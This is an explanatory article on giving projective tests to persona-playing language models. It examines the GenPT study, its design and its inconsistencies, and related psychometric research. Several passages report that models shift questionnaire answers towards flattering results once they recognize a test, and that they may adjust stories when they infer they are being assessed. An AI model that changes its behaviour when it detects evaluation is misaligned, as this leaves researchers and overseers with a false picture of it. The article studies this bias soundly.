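# Projective tests for language models when the answer is withheld: do the responses carry a valid psychological signal?

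## What is a projective test, and why give one to a language model?

In a projective test, a subject interprets ambiguous material, such as a vague picture, an inkblot or the opening words of a sentence, and an examiner infers psychological characteristics from the interpretation. Clinicians developed the best-known examples for people in the first half of the twentieth century. In 2025 and 2026, a few research groups began giving these tests to large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the most developed design. A model plays a person whose depression risk, for example, is on record. The researchers withhold the recorded value from the model, and other models try to infer it from the stories the first model tells.

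### Three instruments and one hypothesis

The Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), which Henry Murray and Christiana Morgan introduced in the 1930s, consists of 31 cards, most of them pictures of people in unclear situations. The examiner asks for a story about each card that covers what is happening, what led up to it, what the characters think and feel, and how it ends. For a card that shows a silhouette against a bright window, one subject might describe a student who has finished the last exam and leans out to look at the stars, while another might describe a man who has lost his job and is deciding whether to jump. Many raters score such stories with SCORS-G, a clinical system of eight scales from 1 to 7 that cover, among other things, the complexity of the characters, the emotional tone of their relationships and the handling of aggression. Higher scores indicate more adaptive functioning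 (Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues, 2026, *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*).

The Rorschach test uses ten symmetrical inkblots. The examiner asks what each one might be, and then what makes it look that way. "A bat, because these parts spread out like wings" is a conventional answer. "An animal hit by a car, because the edges look torn" may fit the same blot, and a coder would record the damage. Coders also note how well each answer matches the shape of the blot.

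A sentence completion test (SCT) uses unfinished sentences instead of pictures. The subject receives an opening such as "I feel that my father is always ..." and finishes it. A rater would put "busy, but he rings on Sundays" and "disappointed in me" at different points on a scale from well adjusted to severely conflicted.

All three rest on the projective hypothesis, which holds that people faced with ambiguous material supply the structure themselves, drawing on their own needs and conflicts. Wang and colleagues credit the idea to Lawrence Frank's 1939 article on projective methods. *X-Rays of Inner Worlds*, Lemov's (2011) history of the American projective test movement, traces the first published use of "projective technique" to Frank's work in 1939. Researchers such as the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn, whom Lemov quotes, valued the tests for bringing out both what people prefer to hide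 and what they do not know about themselves. Psychologists still use picture stories to study implicit motives, the lasting preferences that people cannot report on request, according to the review *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives*. Another review, *Projective in Time*, acknowledges that it remains controversial whether the tests reveal such things about people.

A weaker, statistical version of the projective hypothesis would be enough, and it doesn't require a language model to have an unconscious. An ambiguous picture fits many stories, and the model has to produce one. If the prompt describes a widower who sleeps badly and has stopped answering the phone, bleak stories become more likely. But the change may not be regular enough for a reader who sees only the stories to infer the widower's state. A bleak story can also come from the picture itself or from the stories people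 usually tell about similar pictures.

### A model as a test subject

To make a model an examinee, researchers put a persona profile in its prompt, which is a text describing the person the model is to play. Wang and colleagues use mental-health profiles that cover demographic facts such as age and occupation, the person's current troubles and a manner of speaking. The target state is the trait or condition the researchers want to recover, here depression risk on four levels from 0 to 3. The ground-truth label is the level the dataset records for that persona. The experimenter holds the label, collects the stories, passes them to the scoring models and checks whether their final estimate matches the label.

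Profiles differ greatly in how directly they reveal their labels. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built 50 personas by drawing scores on the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) and turning each score into adjectives, with intensifiers from "a bit" to "extremely". Such a persona almost states its label, so recovering the label mainly shows that the model can follow a description. Recovering depression from a profile that recounts a bad year but never mentions depression is harder and more informative.

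Wang and colleagues write the examinee as X = M | P, the model M given the persona P. This notation distinguishes their test from tests of M alone, such as the one by Dzega and colleagues, who gave seven TAT pictures to 15 models without assigning a persona and read the scores as a description of the models themselves. Researchers can check a reading of an assigned persona against its label, but no dataset provides such a label for a model's own traits, such as GPT-5's self-esteem.

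M still affects the responses after P is added. *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the traits models showed while playing a role depended significantly on model parameters. So if a persona with a severe label tells a hopeful story, the hope may come from the profile or from the tendencies of the model playing it. Telling which requires an experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed. The same study found that models' questionnaire scores fluctuated more from one sitting to the next than people's did, and that rewording the items also changed the scores. This is a failure of reliability, a term that needs careful definition.

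### What makes a reading good

Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Criterion validity is the degree to which a test's results agree with an independent record of what it is meant to measure. In persona experiments, that record is the persona's label. A test can be reliable without having criterion validity. For example, if four out of ten personas have the label 2, a test that puts all ten at level 2 on every run is perfectly reliable but wrong about six of them.

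Simple percentages of agreement can mislead, because two sets of ratings will often coincide by luck. Weighted kappa corrects for this. It gives full credit for an exact match and partial credit for a near miss. With four levels and the linear weights that Wang and colleagues use, a miss by one level earns two thirds of a point, a miss by two levels one third, and a miss by three levels nothing. Then

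κ = (observed credit − credit expected by chance) / (1 − credit expected by chance),

so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

Suppose two runs of a test each rate ten personas, placing nine at level 2 and one at level 3, but the persona at level 3 differs between runs. Eight of the ten ratings match exactly and the other two get 2/3 credit each, so the average credit is (8 + 2 × 2/3) / 10, or about 0.933. Assigning nine 2s and one 3 at random in each run would give an average of 0.94, so κ is about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. If both runs had placed the same persona at level 3, κ would have been 1. In a small sample where most ratings are alike, one or two personas can determine κ.

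### The case against questionnaires

Most earlier work measured personas with questionnaires. The subject rates statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative" on a scale, and a fixed key turns the ratings into scores. Wang and colleagues argue for a different method because the standard questionnaires appear in models' training data and because models tend to choose answers that make the respondent look good.

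In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how far the first complaint holds for 21 models and four well-known questionnaires on personality, values, morality and "dark" traits. Verbatim recall was patchy. When asked for an item by its number, the average model produced text about as close to the real item as a plain definition of the trait was (a similarity of 0.31 against 0.32). When one key word was blanked out, models supplied it for 39% of items on average, though GPT-5 did so for 79%.

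The models were good at identifying what the items measure. When asked to match items to traits, they scored 0.94 on average, where 1 is perfect and guessing on the Big Five questionnaire would yield 0.2. When the researchers named a target score and asked for the answer that would produce it, GPT-5 missed by 0.10 points on average on a five-point scale, while random answers would miss by 1.73. Han and colleagues treat all of this as contamination, but matching items to traits hardly requires memory, since anyone who reads "talkative" can guess that the item concerns extraversion. If the models infer what an item measures from its wording, testers have a harder problem than contamination, because writing new items would not solve it.

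Evidence that models drift towards flattering answers comes from *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of varying size, with a fresh session for each batch. Larger batches gave a model more clues about what kind of test it was taking. As batches grew from one item to twenty, GPT-4's scores moved towards the desirable end of all five traits, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of the human population. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale. Five random items were enough for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 to identify a personality survey more than 90% of the time, and telling GPT-4 outright that it was taking one affected its scores about as much as showing it five items. Paraphrasing the items left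 the bias in place, which is evidence against a simple explanation based on memorized wording. Reverse-coding the items cut the bias by about half.

Okada and colleagues tested nine newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and compared their answers when told to be honest with their answers when told to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction shifted every model in the desirable direction on every trait, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. This supports the earlier finding but doesn't replicate it, because a model that can shift its answers when told to may not do so unasked.

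The same experiment also weakens the case for projective tests. Okada and colleagues rebuilt the questionnaire as 30 pairs of statements, matched so that neither statement in a pair looked much better than the other, and asked the models which one fitted the persona better. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. For most models, the scores still correlated with the persona's true profile at 0.5 or above, though the correlations were somewhat lower than with rating scales. A researcher worried only about flattering answers could therefore fix the questionnaire instead of using a projective test.

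A deeper objection is that questionnaire scores may predict little about how a model writes. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested this with eight open models. They took 104 real queries, each with five candidate replies that human raters had linked to particular values and personality traits, and computed how probable each reply was under each model. A model that rates itself as benevolent ought to favor benevolent replies. They ranked the values and traits by each method and compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Two questionnaires for the same constructs agreed well, at 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality. Questionnaires and reply probabilities agreed at only 0.28 to 0.31 for values and 0.11 to 0.26 for personality. Human participants' questionnaire profiles,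 by contrast, did predict which of these replies they identified with.

Song and colleagues suspected that models answer questionnaires so consistently because the items make it obvious what they measure, so they rewrote the items to be less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after everyone else has run out of things to say. On the Big Five questionnaire, the intended trait explained 49% of the variation in answers before the rewrite and 24% after. On the values questionnaire, the share fell from 53% to 43%, a drop that could be due to chance. Some of what looks like a stable personality is therefore the model recognizing which trait an item measures and matching its answers to that trait.

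Their last experiment is the most relevant to personas. The researchers told seven models to answer as, for example, an old person or a right-wing person, and compared the shifts in values with real differences between such groups in the European Social Survey. On the longer values questionnaire, the shifts resembled the human ones, with an average similarity of 0.60, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. In the probabilities the models gave to ready-made replies, the average similarity was −0.03, or almost no relation. Someone who used only the questionnaire would conclude that the impersonation had worked. However, the personas were only demographic, without the detail of a clinical profile, and the method scores ready-made replies rather than text the model writes freely.

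So there is good reason to look at what a persona-playing model writes instead of how it rates itself, and a projective test is one way to do that. But Song and colleagues did not test stories or inkblots, and the complaints about questionnaires can apply to projective tests too. When Wang and colleagues showed Google's Gemini a picture from the original TAT, it named the test and the card number and gave the usual interpretation, so they generated new pictures. New pictures do not hide the test's format, however, and Dzega and colleagues point out that a model may infer from the prompt alone that it is being psychologically assessed and adjust its story accordingly.

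## How is the test run when the examinee is not given the label?

GenPT uses one model to take the test and another to read the results. The examinee M | P responds to a set of items T, made up of pictures, inkblots and sentence openings. Wang and colleagues write the procedure as a chain of three steps:

1. R = (M | P)(T)
2. (sᵢ, Eᵢ) = I(rᵢ)
3. ŷ = D(S, E; task)

The interpreter I turns each response rᵢ in the full set R into scores sᵢ and a written explanation Eᵢ. The diagnostician D receives all the scores S, all the explanations E and the task, such as estimating depression risk, and produces the estimate ŷ. No step takes the label as an input, so information about it can reach ŷ only through the profile P or through data about the persona already encoded in M.

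### Two sets of personas

The mental-health personas come from *AnnaAgent* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025), a system that simulates clients in psychological counseling and shares several authors with GenPT. Its clients are built from two collections of conversations, including D4, a Chinese dataset of dialogues for diagnosing depression. The complete system also updates a client's mood after every exchange and retrieves memories of earlier sessions, but GenPT seems to borrow only the profiles. Each profile includes a depression level and a suicide-risk level, both from 0 to 3. According to *AnnaAgent*'s PyPI page, the public code demonstrates only part of the method because the work involves real patients' counseling records. Outsiders may therefore be unable to rebuild the profiles.

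GenPT uses very few of the profiles. The researchers picked 15 at random to test accuracy. To test stability, they used a second set of 15, for which they already had responses under several conditions. In the conference version of the paper, Wang and colleagues call the two sets disjoint but also report that they share seven profiles, which would leave 23 distinct profiles.

For personality, GenPT uses CharacterRAG, a dataset of 15 anime characters that includes Son Goku and Light Yagami. Park, Han and colleagues (2025) took the material from Namuwiki, a Korean wiki, for *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations*. Annotators rewrote it from each character's point of view and removed editors' speculation and popularity polls. The resulting documents average about 65,000 written characters per persona.

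The personality labels come from the Personality Database, a website where people vote on the types of fictional characters. One label is a Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) type, whose four letters each mark one side of a pair such as extraversion and introversion. The other covers the Big Five, which Park and colleagues list as a five-letter code with two options per letter. GenPT, however, scores each Big Five trait on five levels. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they converted two options into five levels, although their Big Five accuracy figure depends on that conversion.

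### The items and the session

Wang and colleagues questioned four models about the traditional TAT pictures before making new items. The questions tested whether a model could identify the picture, told its standard story and knew background facts such as the date. An answer passed if it showed no strong sign of familiarity. The pass rates on identification were 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21% for GPT-4o, 40% for Llama 3.2 and 93% for Qwen2.5-VL. The stories are weaker evidence of familiarity, since a picture can suggest its usual story to someone who has never seen it.

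The researchers made the new pictures with two image generators, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion. Their prompts asked for soft, monochrome scenes with indistinct faces and without clear expressions, overt emotion, modern technology or text. One prompt describes two figures a short distance apart in a dim, featureless room, one turned slightly away. The inkblot prompts suggest possible answers, such as a bat, a ceremonial mask or a pelvis. Psychology and art reviewers then screened the images for offensive content, psychological usefulness and originality. The 97 sentence openings cover relationships, personal growth, outlook on life and social pressure.

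In one session, the examinee responds to eight pictures, ten inkblots and twenty sentence openings. Four of the pictures show people together, three show someone alone and one shows an environment meant as a metaphor. All ten inkblots appear in the same conversation, so earlier blots and answers remain in the context and can influence later answers.

### From responses to scores

The same model serves as interpreter and diagnostician, with different prompts. Wang and colleagues repeated the scoring on the same examinee responses with three small models, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Intern-S1-mini. Any difference between the three models' estimates for a persona under the same condition therefore comes from the scoring.

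For each picture story, the interpreter assigns a whole number from 1 to 7 on each of the eight SCORS-G scales and cites evidence from the text. GenPT then averages each scale over the eight stories. The interpreter must give a 4 when a story has no evidence for a scale, so the average can hide a strong signal that appears in only a few stories. For example, if two stories contain brutal violence and score 1 for the handling of aggression, while the other six contain no aggression and score 4, the average is (2 × 1 + 6 × 4) / 8 = 3.25, not far below the neutral 4.

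The sentence scale runs in the opposite direction, from 0 for a very positive completion to 6 for severe conflict, with 3 as neutral. The interpreter scores all twenty sentences at once and is instructed not to read between the lines. GenPT then averages the scores within each of five areas, which are family, career, attitudes to oneself, relationships with others and emotion regulation. If each area has four sentences, changing one completion's score from 2 to 6 raises that area's average by a full point.

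The inkblots require the most elaborate scoring. In the preprint by Wang and colleagues, the interpreter reads all ten answers and counts 22 features, which are used in four formulas. They adapted the formulas from clinical practice and left out anything that depends on watching a person, such as hesitation or turning the card.

| Score | Formula | What the terms count |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive processing (CPS) | 2P + FQo − (FQu + 3FQ⁻ + WSumCog) | P: popular answers. FQo, FQu, FQ⁻: answers with an ordinary, unusual or distorted fit to the blot. WSumCog: weighted total of illogical or confused thinking |
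| Affective regulation (ARS) | 2FC − (CF + 2C + C′ + Y + V) | FC, CF, C: answers shaped by color a little, mostly or entirely. C′: black, white or gray. Y: shading. V: depth |
| Interpersonal relations (IRS) | 3M + 2COP + H − [2(AGC + AGM) + 2MOR + 3M⁻] | M: human movement. COP: cooperation. H: whole people. AGC, AGM: aggressive content and movement. MOR: damage or decay. M⁻: human movement with a distorted fit |
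| Stress coping (SCS) | standardize(EA − es), where EA = M + 0.5FC + CF + 1.5C and es = FM + m + Y + T + V + C′ | FM: animal movement. m: movement of objects. T: texture |

Take the first formula with invented counts. An examinee gives ten answers, of which six fit the blot in an ordinary way, three in an unusual way and one badly. Four of the ten are popular answers, and the weighted total for confused thinking is 2. Then

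CPS = 2 × 4 + 6 − (3 + 3 × 1 + 2) = 14 − 8 = 6.

Now suppose the interpreter decides that one of the ordinary answers, not a popular one, fits badly. FQo falls to 5 and FQ⁻ rises to 2, so CPS = 8 + 5 − (3 + 6 + 2) = 2, which is two thirds lower than before.

The interpreter has to judge how well "a bat" fits a blot it cannot see, because the printed prompt contains the examinee's words and the card numbers but no images. The popularity of an answer is also hard to establish. Clinicians know which answers are common for the original cards because many people have taken the test, but Wang and colleagues report no such norms for their new blots.

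The second formula, ARS, uses color responses, but Wang and colleagues' published inkblot style prompt asks for monochromatic black ink. If they used it for every card, an examinee would have no color to respond to, and FC, CF and C should all be zero. ARS would then equal −(C′ + Y + V), which can never be positive. A persona that called a blot a bat "because it is black" would lose a point even though the blot is black.

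GenPT finally standardizes the four inkblot scores, expressing them relative to the average and spread of a comparison group that the researchers don't identify.

The diagnostician receives 17 numbers: eight from the stories, four from the inkblots and five from the sentences. It returns a level from 0 to 3 for depression or suicide risk, a level from 1 to 5 for each Big Five trait, or one side of each MBTI pair. The diagnostician makes these judgments without a formula, using a prompt for each task that Wang and colleagues do not print. It also receives the interpreter's explanations, which cite the examinee's text, so it could ignore the clinical scores and estimate the risk from a few telling phrases.

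### What exactly is withheld

Wang and colleagues write that the examinee's profile contains "related descriptions" but no ground-truth labels. An examinee might read that it is a divorced clerk of 34 who sleeps badly and has lost interest in food, but not that the dataset records its depression risk as 2. Their other statement, that the examinee works "without any knowledge of the target psychological state", is therefore inaccurate. If the profile contained nothing related to depression, the examinee would have no basis for writing different stories as a persona at level 0 and as one at level 3, and the test could not distinguish them.

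For the anime characters, the description is closer to the label. The system prompt names the character and then has three slots, for beliefs and values, psychological traits, and style of speech. The traits slot describes what the test is supposed to recover, leaving out only the type letters and trait levels.

The same template instructs the examinee to "engage with the projective test stimuli in character" and to stay in character "throughout the assessment". These instructions reveal that the examinee is taking a projective test, but the template does not name the state under study.

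The template also fits the mental-health profiles poorly because it has no slot for age, occupation or current troubles. Wang and colleagues do not show how they filled it for those personas. They print a different template in *AnnaAgent*, with slots for demographic facts, recent events, physical and mental condition, a sample statement and speaking style. That template has no slot for the risk level either, but its fixed text describes every client as low-spirited, reticent and lacking motivation. If GenPT used that wording, a persona at level 0 would receive the same description as a persona at level 3.

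The table shows what each party receives. The diagnostician's column follows the formula for D, since its prompt is unavailable.

| Information | Examinee | Interpreter | Diagnostician | Experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona profile | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Pictures and inkblots | Yes | No, only card numbers | No | Yes |
| Sentence openings | Yes | Yes | Only if cited in explanations | Yes |
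| Responses | Yes, its own | Yes | Only passages cited in explanations | Yes |
| Scores and explanations | No | Yes, as their author | Yes | Yes |
| Which state the test is estimating | Not in the printed template | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ground-truth label | No | No | No | Yes |

The examinee is the only model that receives the profile. Keeping the profile from the diagnostician matters as much as withholding the label, because a diagnostician that could read about the clerk's sleep and appetite would not need the stories.

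### Two accounts of the same experiment

Wang and colleagues gave conflicting accounts of how they ran the test, one in their preprint and another in the version published in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

| Feature | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures available | 28 | 40 |
| Inkblots available | 13, with spares for two cards | 10 |
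| Mental-health profiles available | 1,338 | 1,074 |
| Themes of the eight pictures | People together, people alone, environments | Social interaction, conflict and trauma, moral and identity themes |
| Scoring of each story | One prompt for all eight scales | A separate prompt for each scale |
| Coding of inkblots | 22 counts | Eight features, including the part of the blot used |
| MBTI questionnaire used for comparison | 60 statements rated from 1 to 7 | 16 forced choices |
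| Suicide questionnaire used for comparison | 19 items | 21 items |

The last difference may only reflect how the items were counted, because the published suicide scale has 21 items, of which 19 contribute to the score. The other differences are harder to reconcile because both versions report the same results, with accuracy matching to the third decimal place. A questionnaire with 60 rated statements and one with 16 forced choices would be very unlikely to produce identical errors and stability figures, so at least one version must misdescribe what the researchers did.

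Some of the discrepancies could change how a reader interprets the results. Pictures of conflict and trauma are likely to produce darker stories than pictures of someone alone, whatever the persona. Using a separate prompt for each scale requires 64 scoring calls per session instead of eight, and makes it less likely that one strong impression of a story will influence all eight scores.

Both versions name the three scoring models and the four models in the recognition check, but neither names the examinee model, M, or the model that answered the comparison questionnaires. The preprint describes the examinees only as multimodal, or able to take images as well as text. Without knowing M, a reader cannot tell whether the stories came from a model like Gemini, which usually recognized the old TAT pictures, or one like Qwen2.5-VL, which seldom did. Other researchers also cannot repeat the first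 step of the chain from the paper alone.

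## Why keep the examinee from knowing the target state?

GenPT's examinee is not given its label but knows that it is taking a projective test. An examinee is blind to the label if it has not received the recorded value of the target state, and blind to the purpose if it does not know what the researchers are measuring, or even that they are testing it. Four invented prompts for the 34-year-old divorced clerk show that an examinee can be blind to one but not the other.

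| | Blind to the purpose | Aware of the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Blind to the label | "You are a divorced clerk who sleeps badly. Write a short story about this picture." | "You are a divorced clerk who sleeps badly. You are taking a test for depression. Tell a story about this picture." |
| Aware of the label | "You are a divorced clerk with severe depression. Write a short story about this picture." | "You are a divorced clerk with severe depression. You are taking a test for depression. Tell a story about this picture." |

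Wang and colleagues rely on both kinds of blindness. They withhold the labels, and they argue that ambiguous material hides the purpose of the assessment, so that the model's safety training doesn't push its answers in a flattering direction. Anyone can read the prompt to confirm that the labels were withheld, but it is harder to check whether the purpose was hidden, because that depends on what the model infers from the prompt and the pictures.

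An examinee that knows the target state might repeat the label, act out a stereotype of that state, or manage the impression it makes. Preventing these problems does not always require the same kind of ignorance.

### Circularity

Suppose the clerk's prompt says "You have severe depression." Given a picture of a figure at a window, the model writes a story about a man who sees no way out. A scoring model reads the story and estimates severe depression. The estimate matches the label, but the experiment has only shown that the scoring model can recover a phrase from the first model's prompt.

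If a language model can turn the name of a condition into text typical of that condition, and a reader with the same associations can guess the name from the text, then researchers who tell the examinee its label should expect high accuracy. They should expect it even from a test that could never detect a condition nobody had named.

In an early study, *PersonaLLM* (2024), Jiang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outright which side of each Big Five trait to play, such as introverted or extraverted, and asked each persona for a personal story. Human readers identified some of the traits with up to 80% accuracy.

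In *PsyPlay*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 roles with stated traits, graded from "a bit" to "extremely", and had pairs of roles discuss an everyday problem. They told the roles not to mention their personality types. GPT-3.5 then read each dialogue and judged whether a speaker was high or low on the assigned traits, and it was right 80.31% of the time. In a separate sample, human annotators agreed with 88% of its judgments, so the traits were visible to people too. Forbidding the word evidently doesn't remove the circularity, because a model that has been told which trait to show can still convey it through associations.

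The success rate was 90.71% for positive traits, such as high agreeableness, and 61.57% for negative ones. Some of the successes on positive traits may not be due to the prompt, since a model that sounds agreeable by default will seem agreeable in any role. Higgs-Llama-3 70B, a model trained for role-play, showed almost no gap (77.68% for positive traits and 78.69% for negative ones). Yang and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5's gap to its training in positive values. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause, but it shows that the choice of examinee model affects the success rate even when the prompt contains the answer.

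Withholding the label from the model is the only way to answer the circularity argument. A model whose prompt contains "severe depression" could reproduce that label as easily in a magazine story as in a test response.

### Caricature

An actor who knows only that the part is "a depressed patient" may slump, speak slowly and cry, because that is the familiar picture of depression. The argument depends on performers having such a stereotype in mind, the name of the diagnosis evoking it, and many people with the condition behaving differently. If so, a test validated on performers who know the diagnosis has been validated on the stereotype, and it might miss a depressed clerk who jokes at work and lies awake at night.

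Wang and colleagues' *AnnaAgent* mentions an apparent human precedent, citing Kühne, Maaß and Weck (2021) for the finding that standardized patients (people who play patients in therapist training) seemed more realistic when they had not read a detailed script. A randomized trial that Kühne co-authored found the reverse.

*The authenticity of simulated patients in psychotherapy training and research* (Ay-Bryson, 2021) describes the trial. Fifty-nine students each played the same depressed patient in two sessions of about ten minutes with the same therapist. Before the first session, all read a short script with the diagnosis and the patient's basic circumstances. Between the sessions, 29 students read a detailed script that included body language and feelings, while the other 30 read an unrelated text about machine learning. Two raters who did not know the design scored authenticity from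 0 to 3. In the first session, the groups scored about the same, at 1.32 and 1.38. In the second, the students with the detailed script scored 2.31 and the others 1.49, so *AnnaAgent* may have the finding backwards.

Every student in the trial knew the diagnosis, so the trial compares a less detailed script with a more detailed one and can't show the effect of knowing the diagnosis. The rating scale also detects caricature poorly. On five of its ten items, raters judge whether the person's posture, facial expressions, gestures, speech and behavior are "appropriate for the disorder", so a student who played the stereotype perfectly would score well.

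A more telling test is whether observers can pick out the actors. Ay-Bryson reviews two earlier attempts. In one, the actors had a single training session, and most students could tell them from psychiatric patients. In the other, the actors had about four hours of training, and experienced psychiatrists failed to detect them in 60.40% of cases. In *Can Psychotherapy Trainees Distinguish Standardized Patients From Real Patients?*, the actors trained for 12 hours, and 28 trainee therapists then watched videos of four actors and two real patients. The trainees' estimates of how likely each person was to be a real patient did not differ significantly between actors and patients. Two real patients are too few to establish that the actors were indistinguishable, but it seems that people who know the diagnosis can avoid overacting if they prepare.

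Language models have a different problem. *The Average Patient* (2026) gave 17 models one-line personas that named a condition and its severity, then had them complete standard symptom questionnaires. One was the PHQ-9, on which respondents rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The researchers compared each model with real respondents who had the same total score, so that overall severity could not explain the differences.

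They hypothesized that a model answers each item at the level typical of the named severity. For depression, that would mean nearly all 1s for mild, 2s for moderate and 3s for severe. Two "moderate" patients would then both give nine 2s, for a total of 18. Two real people could also reach 18 by answering 3 to six items and 0 to the other three. If they had no zeros in common, their answers would differ by 3 points on six items, for a combined difference of 18 points.

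The models came fairly close to this. At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, they answered "not at all" to between 0 and 4.5% of items, against 10 to 15% for real respondents. Two real responses differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two responses from the same model. Most of the real respondents came from general population surveys, but patients entering a depression trial were even less likely to report all nine symptoms (2.5%, against 5.0% of survey respondents with the same totals). The models also often left out less typical symptoms. On a questionnaire about bodily symptoms, they reported fainting in 21% of responses, against 76% for people with the same totals. Larger models, reasoning and changes to the prompt made the responses less uniform but didn't remove the problem.

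So the models do have a stock figure, but it is more an average patient than a melodramatic one, with nearly every typical symptom at a middling level. It is also somewhat too ill, since the median PHQ-9 total with the label "mild" was 12, although the mild range ends at 9.

In conversation, simulated patients also tend to be alike in how quickly they move on from their problems. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) had seven models play patients under two prompting frameworks, using profiles taken from crowd-sourced and acted conversations about depression. At every point in the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients' messages showed them still stuck on the problem. The simulated patients began to move on by about the third turn, and their messages soon turned positive. Words associated with depression appeared in a larger share of the simulated messages than the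 human ones, but at a lower rate per 1,000 tokens. The larger share may reflect length rather than exaggeration, since the simulated messages were much longer and a long message has more chances to contain at least one such word. In *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025), trainee and professional counselors who practiced with another simulator likewise found that its patients were mostly motivated and ready for change.

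One result in *The Average Patient* also complicates the circularity argument. The researchers had an assessment agent interview simulated patients and estimate their severity, which is close to what GenPT does with stories. When the patients' prompts named a severity, the agent placed only a quarter of them in the right range, no better than guessing among four equally common ranges. When the prompts contained a real person's symptom profile instead, it placed about half correctly. A stated label may therefore be easy to recover if it says whether someone is agreeable, but hard to recover if it says whether a depression is mild or moderate, because the model inflates the severity. GenPT estimates degrees of risk, so giving its examinees their labels might not have produced the high scores that the circularity argument predicts.

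The risk of caricature, like that of circularity, depends on whether the examinee knows the name of the condition. The name can prompt a stereotyped portrayal whether or not the examinee suspects a test.

### Impression management

A job applicant who realizes that a questionnaire measures conscientiousness can claim to be punctual. To steer the result, a subject needs a preferred outcome, an idea of what the test measures, and some knowledge of which answers produce which results. This is a reason to hide the test's purpose from the subject. Hiding the level a clinician has recorded would achieve nothing with a human subject, since people who want to hide their misery don't need to know that level.

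When Morgan and Murray introduced the TAT in 1935, they presented it to subjects as a test of imagination. The ambiguous material also made responses harder to fake, because it is less obvious how to look healthy in a story about a violin than in an answer to "I feel sad".

The obstacle can be overcome. In *Faking Psychosis on the Rorschach* (1980), Albert, Fox and Kahn asked Rorschach experts to diagnose people from their test records. The records came from psychotic patients, healthy people who answered honestly, and healthy people told to fake psychosis, some of whom had first heard a description of schizophrenia. The experts diagnosed psychosis in 48% of their judgments of the patients, 46% for the uncoached fakers, 72% for the coached fakers and 24% for the honest healthy group. The coached fakers looked more psychotic than the patients, which also supports the caricature argument, since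 they had both the diagnosis and a textbook account of it.

People do not always exaggerate when they fake symptoms, though. *The Average Patient* reanalyzed a study in which 39 uninjured students could gain a tuition discount by pretending to have been injured. They and 69 students with real injuries completed a questionnaire on 20 post-traumatic symptoms. At the same total score, the fakers answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as the injured students, a difference that could be due to chance. By the same comparison, all 17 models gave that answer less than 0.37 times as often when playing an injured student honestly. When playing a faker instead, 15 of the models had higher totals and a larger share of "extremely" answers, while the human fakers did not have higher totals than the injured students. So evidence about how people fake a test is a poor guide to how a model will do it.

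A persona's flattering answers could have two sources. The clerk might want to hide depression from a stranger, or the model playing the clerk might lean towards cheerful text because of its training, whatever the clerk would want. Hiding the test's purpose deals with the first, since a character has no reason to fool a test it doesn't know about, but it may not deal with the second. Salecha and colleagues found that models' flattering answers come partly from recognizing a test. In *PsyPlay*, though, the roles were only chatting, with no mention of a test, and GPT-3.5 still had trouble playing people with negative traits.

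Withholding the label could even make this second problem worse. The words "severe depression" explicitly cue the examinee to write something bleak. Without them, a few details about sleep and appetite have to outweigh the model's tendency to write cheerfully.

### Is a description just a longer label?

A skeptic could accept all three arguments and still deny that GenPT's design addresses them. If the profile says that the clerk sleeps badly, has no appetite and sees no point in getting up, it describes depression without using the word.

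*PsyPlay* provides some evidence for the skeptic's view. Besides stating the traits, Yang and colleagues gave each role a one-sentence life story that a model had written to match them. When they removed the stated traits and kept the life story, the success rate fell only slightly, from 90.71% to 90.61% for positive traits and from 61.57% to 59.02% for negative ones. However, removing the life story and keeping the stated traits also made little difference, with rates of 88.08% and 61.38%. They report no run without both, so it is unclear how much either one adds to the way GPT-3.5 talks anyway.

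The standard reply is that a description at least requires an inference from circumstances to behavior. This is true but weaker than it sounds, because an examinee that knows its label also has to make an inference, from "severe depression" to a story about a figure at a window. What a description adds is variety. *The Average Patient* puts this in mathematical form. If H measures variety in bits, then

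H(answers) ≤ H(personas) + Σₖ H(answer to item k | persona).

The variety in a group's answers can't exceed the variety in its personas plus the randomness in the answers to individual items. If the personas differ only in which of four severities they name, they contribute at most 2 bits of variety. A set of 400 different client descriptions can contribute up to log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits.

If personas are given only a label, all those at level 3 are the same persona. Descriptions let them differ, so the clerk might be at level 3 with insomnia and no appetite, and a retired teacher might be there with guilt and exhaustion. If a scorer places both at level 3 from their stories alone, it has detected something two different people have in common, which is a better result than recognizing the same stock figure twice.

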